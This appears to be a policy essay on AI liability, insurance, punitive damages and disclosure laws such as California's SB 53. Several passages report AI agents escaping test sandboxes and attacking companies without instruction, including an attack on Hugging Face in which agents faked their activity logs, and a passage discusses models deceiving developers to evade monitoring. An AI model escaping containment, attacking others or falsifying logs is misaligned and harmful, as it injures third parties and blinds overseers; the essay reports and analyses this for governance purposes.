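Punitive damages therefore work only if accidents a firm can pay for are much more common than catastrophes. With 20 such accidents for every catastrophe, a court can hold the $50 billion firm accountable for a harm of about 20 times its value. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the same rule. With 1,000 such accidents per catastrophe, the law can cover harms 1,000 times larger than anyone could insure, but with ten it probably can't deter the most extreme risks.

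Punitive damages can work for the largest developers even when a related accident is less likely. A firm worth $1.5 trillion could pay for the $1 trillion catastrophe in full, so punitive damages would be unnecessary. If it ran a 1% risk of a $16 trillion pandemic, N would be $145 billion, and the firm could pay the necessary award if the related accident had at least about a 10% chance of happening.

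### Will there be a warning?

Weil admits that the plan fails if developers don't expect any near misses, but argues that it can work even if none happen. If a statute sets the rule in advance, a developer that expects a near miss will spend money to avoid it, and the courts may never hear a case.

Near misses involving AI agents have already happened. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that agents escaped test environments and attacked companies without instruction. Near misses with biological weapons would be harder to use in court, because a group that tries and fails to make a virus with a model's help may leave nobody with an injury to sue over.

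A developer might also prevent the warnings without making the catastrophe less likely. For example, it could train its agents to stay out of hospitals without fixing the flaw that makes them ignore instructions. Weil's formula is meant to remove the incentive to do this. If the firm halves the chance of the small accident but leaves N unchanged, the award doubles, so the firm's expected payment stays the same.

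That defense stops working when the award exceeds what the firm is worth. The $50 billion firm is close to that limit when the accident's chance is 20%. If it reduced the chance to 5% and did nothing about the catastrophe, its models would look safer and its expected punitive payment would fall from $9.5 billion to $2.5 billion. In comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and says that courts should give the elasticities a lot of weight. Doing so can direct the punishment to the right accidents, but it doesn't increase the amount a firm is able to pay.

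Hiding an incident costs a firm even less. A firm that would owe $47.5 billion for a break-in has a very strong reason to hide it. OpenAI allegedly kept quiet about most of its incidents when far less money was at stake.

### Could juries do this, and would judges let them?

To estimate N, Weil suggests that experts list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would test whether the model is capable of it, estimate how likely the model would be to do it, and multiply that probability by the harm. The sum is a minimum, since the experts will have missed some possibilities. The jury has to judge what the developer should have known at the time, without letting the accident inflate the estimate.

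In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout, who now works for an AI insurance company, doubts that this would work. Trout expects the juries' estimates to be improvised and to vary widely, so developers might decide that hiring good lawyers is a safer investment than building good safeguards.

Weil replies, fairly, that regulators also have to estimate the risk, and must do so before anyone has seen how the model fails. He also told Filan, in the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that inaccurate jury awards are acceptable as long as they aren't too high or too low on average, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

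But inaccuracy does matter when a firm can't pay the larger awards. Suppose the right award is $47.5 billion, but half of juries award $20 billion and half award $75 billion. The average award is right, but the $50 billion firm would pay either $20 billion or $50 billion, for an average of $35 billion. Erratic juries would therefore weaken deterrence for the firms the proposal is meant for.

Existing law is a bigger obstacle, because most states require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and a developer that released a model after ordinary testing will rarely have acted with either. Weil told Filan that two better-known scholars, Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, had argued for basing punitive damages on deterrence, but that courts hadn't followed their advice. Legislatures could drop the requirement, but many have instead capped punitive damages, as the Institute for Legal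 Reform (2023), a business lobby, notes with approval.

The U.S. Constitution also limits these awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court threw out a punitive award of $145 million in a case with $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional. The awards in Weil's drug trial are 200 times compensation. At nine times compensation, the smaller accident would have to cause about $5.3 billion in damage to support a $47.5 billion award.

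The Court has sometimes allowed judges to consider harm that didn't happen. In 1993 it upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a fraudulent scheme that had cost the victim $19,000, partly because the scheme could have cost much more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it explained that the potential harm had to be to the plaintiff, and that juries can't punish a company for injuring people outside the case. Nearly all of N is potential harm to such people.

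Weil thinks a statute could solve much of this, because the limits exist partly to give companies fair notice of what they may owe. Notice would help with the multiple, but it doesn't obviously answer the rule in *Philip Morris*. Hubbard argues in *Substantive Due Process Limits on Punitive Damages Awards* that the Court's approach since 1996 has been unclear and poorly grounded in theory, but a legislature that wants developers to pay for near misses would be unwise to count on the Court changing its mind. The legislature could instead make them pay the state a civil penalty, which would avoid the rules for jury awards, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

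### What compulsory insurance could add

Weil would combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and tell the developer how much cover to buy, instead of simply allowing or forbidding the release.

An insurer that will have to pay for accidents has reasons to act like a regulator. It can inspect clients, make them pay the first part of any loss, charge careful ones less, and refuse to cover those that don't meet its standards. Some insurers have also paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter laws. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, offers cyber insurance as a model, since applicants fill in long questionnaires about their security and pay less if it is good.

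But insurance also makes clients less careful, because someone else will pay for their accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also by Trout, lists cases in which insurers made little effort to counter this. Some charged too little to win customers, and others encouraged their clients to comply superficially or hide information. In a passage that Trout quotes on the LawAI site, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff predict similar trouble with AI, because insurers' prices probably won't reward firms for making their AI safer.

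Trout thinks insurers could do better with frontier developers under the right conditions. Because there are only a few large developers, an insurer could study each one closely. But if several insurers compete, a strict one may lose clients to a lax one, and an insurer that pays for safety research also helps its rivals. Trout would therefore require developers to insure against catastrophes through a single specialized insurer, preferably one that the developers own jointly. The law would forbid a developer to use an insurer that it alone owned, since it would then be insuring itself.

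Insurance can't supply enough money for the largest harms. Trout puts the limit of private cover for one company at about $20 billion, and Weil told Filan that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital, so a single $1 trillion claim would use up nearly all of it. If a regulator required a developer to insure against that much harm, no insurer could write the policy, so the requirement would amount to a ban.

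Suppose the law makes the $50 billion firm buy $20 billion of cover. The safeguards would reduce the insurer's expected loss from $0.2 billion to $0.1 billion, so a fair premium discount is $0.1 billion. With the $0.25 billion reduction in the firm's own expected loss, the firm would save $0.35 billion, still far less than the safeguards' $1 billion cost. The insurer also has no financial reason to insist on them.

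Compulsory insurance would have more effect on a startup with $1 billion, because $20 billion of cover would greatly increase the amount at stake. It could also restrain overconfident founders, as Weil hopes, because an insurer that shared their optimism would lose money.

A minimum capital requirement would be simpler. The law could require any developer running that risk to have $200 billion in capital, so that the firm in the example would buy the safeguards. But this rule would leave frontier AI to a few very large firms. It would also exclude a smaller firm that had already bought every sensible safeguard, and it would do nothing about harm beyond $200 billion.

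Another option is Friedman's "shared residual liability," which would make the other frontier developers cover what a bankrupt one couldn't pay. Five firms worth $50 billion each would together have $250 billion at stake. If one of them cuts its risk from 1% to 0.5%, the group's expected losses fall by $1.25 billion, which is more than the safeguards cost. But the firm that has to buy the safeguards saves only $0.25 billion of that, so the others need some power to inspect it or to charge it more if it refuses to buy them.

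An insurer jointly owned by AI developers could have the power to enforce safety standards on them. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose one in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. It would also have developers review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. Because the insurer's owners would also be the firms it inspects, they might agree on weak standards. Their strongest reason to agree on demanding ones is that each would have to pay for the others' accidents.

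### What insurers cover now

For years, ordinary business insurance policies covered many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this with the period when insurers were paying for hacks under policies written without hacking in mind. Insurers then excluded hacking from standard policies and sold separate cover for it.

In January 2026 the company that drafts most American insurers' standard liability forms introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation that arise out of generative AI. The second excludes only harms like defamation, and the third applies to injuries and damage from a firm's products or finished work (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By September the exclusion was on thousands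 of policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) warns that the industry's retreat could slow the adoption of AI.

Some insurers have asked for broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to the newsletter *The coverage gap*. AIG also asked for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no immediate plans to do so.

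Insurers worry less about any one error than about the same error occurring everywhere at once. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI camera on a production line that approves thousands of bad parts before anyone notices. An insurer normally relies on most of its clients not having an accident in the same year, which it can't do if they all use the same model. It also has few past claims to base a price on. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, told investors in October that there had been very few AI claims so far, and warned that broad exclusions would cause confusion.

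Insurers sell some AI cover. Munich Re has insured companies against errors by AI models since 2018, and newer firms insure businesses that use AI agents. These policies mainly cover routine failures. Trout notes that existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and that they limit the payment for each claim.

Developers are underinsured even for ordinary lawsuits. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though sources disputed even that figure. The House bill's property-damage threshold for a catastrophe is more than three times as high. Econofact reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead of relying on insurance. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that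 Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. Anthropic warned in the filing that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, adds that there may be no single insurer with the capacity to cover one.

The insurers' retreat gives uninsured developers more reason to be careful, because their own money is at risk. But it also leaves victims with less to collect, and it means that almost no insurer is inspecting developers for catastrophic risk.

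### Nuclear power's shared premiums

In the 1950s, companies wouldn't build nuclear reactors without more accident insurance than private insurers would sell. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy $60 million of private insurance, added $500 million from the government, and capped everyone's liability at the total. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with payments from the industry.

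The system now has these layers:

- The operator of a large reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site.
- If an accident costs more, the owners of all the roughly 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess. Each owes up to about $166 million per reactor, and pays at most about $25 million of it in a year.
- Liability ends when this money runs out, at about $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider what else to do for victims, but it hasn't committed any particular sum.

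In 2024 Congress extended the act to the end of 2065. The shared layer has never had to pay. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American nuclear power plant, cost the private insurers about $71 million.

Every nuclear plant owner would have to pay for an accident at another's plant, so each has a reason to care how safely the others operate, and operators do inspect one another. The prices do little for safety. Trout points out that the government sets its nuclear indemnity fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, so an operator can't lower the fee by being more careful.

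*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), another of Trout's papers, recommends a similar system for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for defined catastrophes, up to a cap, and nobody else could be sued over them. Trout argues that without a cap and a single defendant, insurers would face too much uncertainty to commit their money. Trout also argues that the cap needn't weaken the incentive to be careful, because bankruptcy already limits what a firm can lose. A cap well above the firm's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would put more money at stake than unlimited liability without insurance.

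Even when a firm's liability is unlimited, the government may have to finance the payments, as happened in Japan. Japanese law put no cap on what the owner of the Fukushima plant owed after the meltdowns of 2011, but the owner had only ¥120 billion of insurance for the site. The government now expects the accident to cost about ¥23 trillion, or some $150 billion. It had to lend the company the money to pay victims, and it took a controlling stake. Liability up to the American cap would cover about a tenth of that cost.

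Weil opposes the nuclear model for AI because it ensures that victims get some compensation but does little to prevent accidents. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so the country can rely on safety rules and cap liability. But nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, so Weil wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

Given the dollar amounts, Weil has the stronger argument here. A $16 billion cap would relieve a developer worth $1.5 trillion of liability it could pay. If safeguards would halve a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, they would cut the firm's expected liability by $5 billion without the cap, enough for it to buy them, but by only $80 million with the cap, which is too little. Trout's argument requires a cap higher than the firm's wealth, which for the largest developers means more than $1 trillion.

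### Offshore oil's $75 million cap

When the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, 11 workers died and oil flowed for 87 days. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the companies responsible for such a spill to pay the full cost of cleanup, but capped their liability for other damage, such as fishermen's lost income, at $75 million. A fund supported by a tax on oil could pay up to $1 billion more.

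BP, which operated the well, paid far more. It promised not to use the cap, set up a $20 billion fund for claims, and eventually put the total cost at more than $65 billion. The cap would have given BP little protection anyway, because it didn't apply if the company had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules. In 2014 a judge found BP grossly negligent.

A smaller company might have gone bankrupt, leaving the public to pay for most of the damage. Offshore operators only had to show that they could pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on how much oil they might spill. After the disaster, some senators tried to raise the liability cap to $10 billion. Smaller drillers objected that they couldn't get that much insurance and would have to leave the Gulf to the largest companies. Congress didn't raise the cap, and regulators have since increased it only for inflation,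 to about $168 million in 2023.

The drillers were probably right about the insurance, but the cap can still do harm. If a company can drill only because someone else will bear the cost of a blowout, the cap is a subsidy, and the company may be drilling wells that aren't worth the risk. Some subsidies are worth paying because the product helps people who never buy it. Vaccine makers got liability protection for that reason, and a government might decide that some AI research also deserves a subsidy. It would do better to pay for that research directly, as Weil proposes, so that the developer still loses money when it is careless.

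The size of such a subsidy is also hard to estimate. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated that the nuclear cap was worth about $22 million a year to each reactor. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000. The value depends on the chance of an accident that has never happened in the United States, and estimates for AI would probably differ even more.

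A liability cap is easiest to defend when it is higher than the firm could pay alone, when insurance or a shared fund covers the difference, and when a firm that breaks safety rules loses the cap's protection. Price-Anderson has the shared fund, and the oil law had the exception for firms that break the rules. A cap for frontier developers would need both, and it would have to rise with their wealth.

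### Charging developers in advance

Trout's most ambitious proposal would give developers an incentive for safety before any accident happens. The government would promise to cover catastrophes that private insurers can't, and developers would pay a risk-based fee for that promise each time they trained a large model. For the $50 billion firm, the fee would be $9.5 billion without the safeguards and $4.75 billion with them. The firm would therefore buy the safeguards even if it expected no near miss and no lawsuit.

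The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers' own. Each expert would estimate the risk and predict how the others would answer. Experts would earn more for answers that were more common than the group had predicted. In theory, honesty is then each expert's best strategy if most of the others are honest. To stop developers from lying to lower their fees, the government could ignore a firm's own answers when setting its fee. It would also fine developers for colluding. The fees would help pay for safety research, and the government would contribute more to projects that several developers chose to support.

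Weil told Filan that a tax suits carbon dioxide better than AI. Every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but two models of the same size can pose very different risks, and nobody can reliably measure the difference before release. If officials could measure it, Weil added, they could simply decide which models to allow.

That objection is serious, because even an honest survey is limited by what the experts know. If they underestimated the risk tenfold, the fee would fall to $0.95 billion and the safeguards would no longer be worth buying. Trout admits that the survey method needs more testing. But Weil's juries would rely on the same experts, and his approach would work only if a smaller accident happened first, someone sued over it, and the firm could pay the award.

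The government's promise would be worthless for the worst outcomes, since a government can't compensate anyone for human extinction. Trout accepts this and regards the fee in such cases as a tax on dangerous work rather than insurance. The developer would still have to pay it before training began.

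## Do disclosure duties and fines change what developers do?

Insurance and fees would charge a developer for the risk it takes. The laws passed so far are less demanding. They require the largest developers to publish or file their safety rules and report serious incidents, and they penalize those that don't. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, and the European Union's AI Act has placed related duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Illinois has also enacted a law, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes, and that law also requires independent audits.

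In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the thinking behind SB 53. Developers have most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions and collects evidence that could justify stricter rules later. The act could provide this evidence without making any developer more careful. Whether it makes them more careful depends on what they promise and the consequences they face for breaking a promise.

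### Making a promise binding

The leading developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. If one of them broke its own framework, it risked bad publicity, and a prosecutor who wanted to act had to argue that the broken promise had deceived someone. SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), changes this for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a firm must:

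- publish a framework that describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces catastrophic risk, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of models it uses only internally;
- follow that framework;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarizing its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part;
- report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services;
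- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million for each violation. Directors who knowingly allow a violation also risk a shareholder suit.

Within six weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards once a model posed "high" cybersecurity risk, to stop it from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which Altman said was its first model to reach that level. The Midas Project said OpenAI hadn't put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could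 also work alone for long periods, and that its tests suggested this model couldn't. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of such autonomy.

SB 53 excuses a false statement that a firm made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. OpenAI's honesty about how it read its own rule would therefore help only against the claim that it made a false statement. A court would have to decide what the rule meant. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

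### Why a firm may promise less

SB 53 requires a framework to cover a list of topics, but it sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law amounts to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". If OpenAI had promised only to take "appropriate measures," the Midas Project would have had much less to complain about. A developer can also withdraw an inconvenient promise instead of breaking it, as long as it publishes the revised plan and a justification within 30 days.

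Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development at certain danger points, according to a Future of Life Institute assessment cited in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Anthropic changed its commitment in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. Competition is a likelier cause than the law, because Anthropic's new rule was about what competitors had already released, and a $1 million fine seems far too small to explain the change.

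Bigger fines would make this problem worse. If breaking a promise could cost $1 billion, a developer's lawyers would delete every sentence from the framework that a court could enforce. A law with serious penalties therefore needs a minimum standard that the developer doesn't write.

The ban on false statements may also discourage developers from speaking openly. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, discussing *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, argued that companies will find it safest to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The good-faith exception reduces that danger, and large developers can't say nothing, because they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. But an executive who would otherwise have discussed those risks frankly in an interview might still decline to.

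### California, New York and Europe

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought New York's law close to California's. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York kept a much shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, and a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

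The EU comes closer to setting a minimum standard. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, even if it promised less in its own framework.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Firms that sign it must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and send their frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office. They still decide how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so Meta must show in another way that it complies.

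| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | The same | Makers of models with systemic risk, whatever their revenue |
| What the public sees | Safety framework and a report on each model | Largely the same | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where needed |
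| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers, even a startup with no revenue, to report critical incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk. But the act's penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller ones face no fine under it for failing to report an incident.

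There has been little enforcement to learn from. New York's law isn't in force yet, and the European Commission gained the power to fine model makers only four months ago. The caption of the California Department of Justice's November suit against OpenAI, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, does not cite SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

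### The break-in that OpenAI didn't have to report

That hearing was about the attack on Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Most of the act's categories of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Such deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit it.

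KQED reported that this exclusion covers the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that is debatable. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, and METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A court might decide that OpenAI should have reported the attack. In the meantime, a developer that doesn't want to report such an incident can cite Snow's testimony.

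While the bill was pending, lawmakers narrowed the definition by limiting some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, and they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. California can therefore fail to learn of the near misses that would be most useful for preventing a catastrophe. The EU's code, by contrast, gives signers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model even if nobody is hurt, so it might have covered the Hugging Face attack.

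The 15-day reporting period also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. A reporting duty can give a firm a reason to monitor its models less closely, because the firm doesn't have to report incidents it hasn't discovered. A legislature could reduce that incentive by requiring developers to monitor their models and fining those that don't.

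### How much is a fine worth?

A firm that considers only money will compare what it gains by breaking a rule with the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. That is about $185 million a day, so a $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of revenue.

Suppose Anthropic's framework requires a test that would delay a new model, and the model would increase sales by 5%. Each day of delay then costs about $9 million in sales. If the firm has a one-in-ten chance of paying a $1 million fine for skipping the test, the expected fine is $100,000, which outweighs only about 16 minutes of delay. (Lost profit would be less than lost sales, so the real figure is somewhat longer.)

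The size of a fine depends heavily on how it is calculated. The House discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would count each day of a violation as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $1 million for each. The EU caps fines at a share of the firm's turnover. The table assumes the breach lasts 90 days and the firm has a one-in-ten chance of paying the maximum.

| Type of fine | Maximum | Expected fine | Delay it would outweigh |
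|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million per violation, one violation | $1 million | $0.1 million | 16 minutes |
| $1 million per day | $90 million | $9 million | 1 day |
| 3% of turnover, at the third-quarter rate | $2 billion | $200 million | 22 days |

The EU's fine is a weaker deterrent for a firm that grows this fast, because it depends on turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue was only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, 3% of annual turnover is about $170 million, and a two-day delay would cost the firm more than the expected fine.

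Even the $2 billion fine would not make $1 billion of safeguards worth buying unless the developer saw at least a 50% chance of having to pay the fine. A fine is better at deterring violations that save a firm little money, such as failing to file a report, than at making a firm spend heavily on safety.

Commentators disagree about how the state fines add up. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* says the state laws cap total liability for an incident at $1 million to $3 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reads them as allowing several penalties at once, which could exceed the federal draft's $1 million a day. SB 53's wording favors the second reading, since the cap applies "per violation." If a court treated 80 unreported incidents as 80 violations, the maximum would be $80 million, but only if the law required OpenAI to report them.

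Disclosure can change behavior even without large fines. Since 2010, American law has required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although regulators already published those records elsewhere. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners didn't have to report. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%.

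That is encouraging, but a mine's injuries are easy to count and compare. An AI developer chooses many of its own tests and describes the results in its own words. SB 53 also keeps some of the most useful information from the public. Large developers send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential, as are incident reports. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized totals, so investors and customers won't learn which developer has repeatedly lost control of its agents.

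### What a listed developer tells its investors

A developer that sells shares has to be more careful about what it says, because American securities law bans false statements about anything a reasonable investor would consider important. Investors who sue under the main antifraud rule must show that the company made a misleading statement knowingly or recklessly. The rule also covers private share sales, so it applies to OpenAI even though it isn't listed.

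The rules for a public offering are stricter. If the document a company files to sell its shares contains an important falsehood, or leaves out an important fact that the law required, buyers of those shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Their damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the offering price. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November. If investors learned that its filing had misdescribed its safety tests, and the shares fell 10% below the offering price as a result, buyers could claim up to about $8 billion, which is 8,000 times SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation.

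But buyers can't recover under this rule if the shares still trade above the offering price after the news. The company can also reduce the damages by showing that something else caused the fall in price. Courts dismiss claims over vague statements, such as a company's assurance that it takes safety seriously.

The Boeing case shows how securities law can reach safety claims. After the first 737 Max crash, the company said publicly that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown, although an internal review had already found a safety problem in its flight-control software. In 2022, after a second 737 Max had crashed, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle the Securities and Exchange Commission's charges that it had misled investors.

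Securities law has the same weakness as SB 53, because it punishes misleading statements rather than danger. A developer can tell investors that its models may cause a catastrophe and then release them. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that a company doesn't violate the main antifraud rule by keeping quiet, unless its silence makes its other statements misleading. Shareholders lose money when a danger hurts the share price, so they have little reason to sue over a reckless release that makes the company richer.

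### Protecting employees who speak up

Often only employees know that a developer has broken its framework. Protecting those who report it raises the chance that the firm gets caught, which matters more when the fine is large. If that chance rises from 10% to 20%, a $1 million fine costs the firm another $100,000 on average, but a $2 billion fine costs it another $200 million.

SB 53 forbids a developer to punish employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, but it protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments that narrowed who qualifies, and the Assembly analysis confirms that lawmakers removed contractors. An older California law still protects other employees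 who report lawbreaking.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, and must share those reports with directors at least once a quarter. That could help shareholders who later accuse the board of ignoring warnings, because directors would find it hard to claim they never heard about the problem.

A dispute at OpenAI suggests that the protection may be limited. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI announced on October 9, 2026, that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being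 told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job.

The researchers may well count as covered employees, but SB 53 protects only reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. METR is a private organization, so if OpenAI fired the researchers only for what they told METR, the act probably wouldn't help them, even if everything they said was true.

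The fired employees would have a better case if they had also reported a qualifying danger to their managers. They would need to show that the report probably contributed to their firing. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. That standard is hard to meet, and it could make a developer hesitate to fire someone who has just complained.

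A developer has good reasons to control what information leaves the company, since details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But the three researchers said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because colleagues who can't tell why someone was fired may keep their own concerns to themselves. A legislature could reduce this conflict by approving outside evaluators employees may speak to and setting rules to protect secrets.

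### Should federal law replace the states' rules?

Congress could override all of the state laws, which lawyers call preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to bring such cases, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court to strike the laws down or Congress to override them.

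Supporters of preemption say differing state rules make firms spend money on compliance instead of innovation. Opponents say preemption would remove the only binding rules. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general urged Congress to let states keep using existing laws and developing new ones, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

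The patchwork of state laws is not much of a burden on frontier developers yet. A firm that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours will normally have met California's 15-day deadline too, and the states have copied each other's definitions. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead, provided it is at least as strict. The argument for preemption would be stronger if states imposed conflicting requirements, which may happen because California is already moving beyond disclosure. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In November, his office released next steps on mandatory standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework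 is getting even stronger*).

The Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which would probably include SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would impose similar disclosure duties at the federal level, with daily fines and outside verification. States could still enforce general laws, so California could probably continue its suit against OpenAI.

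The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports objections from both industry groups and safety advocates. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, said the bill's audits and data sharing could expose trade secrets. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". J.B. Branch of Public Citizen warned that the bill is "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it.

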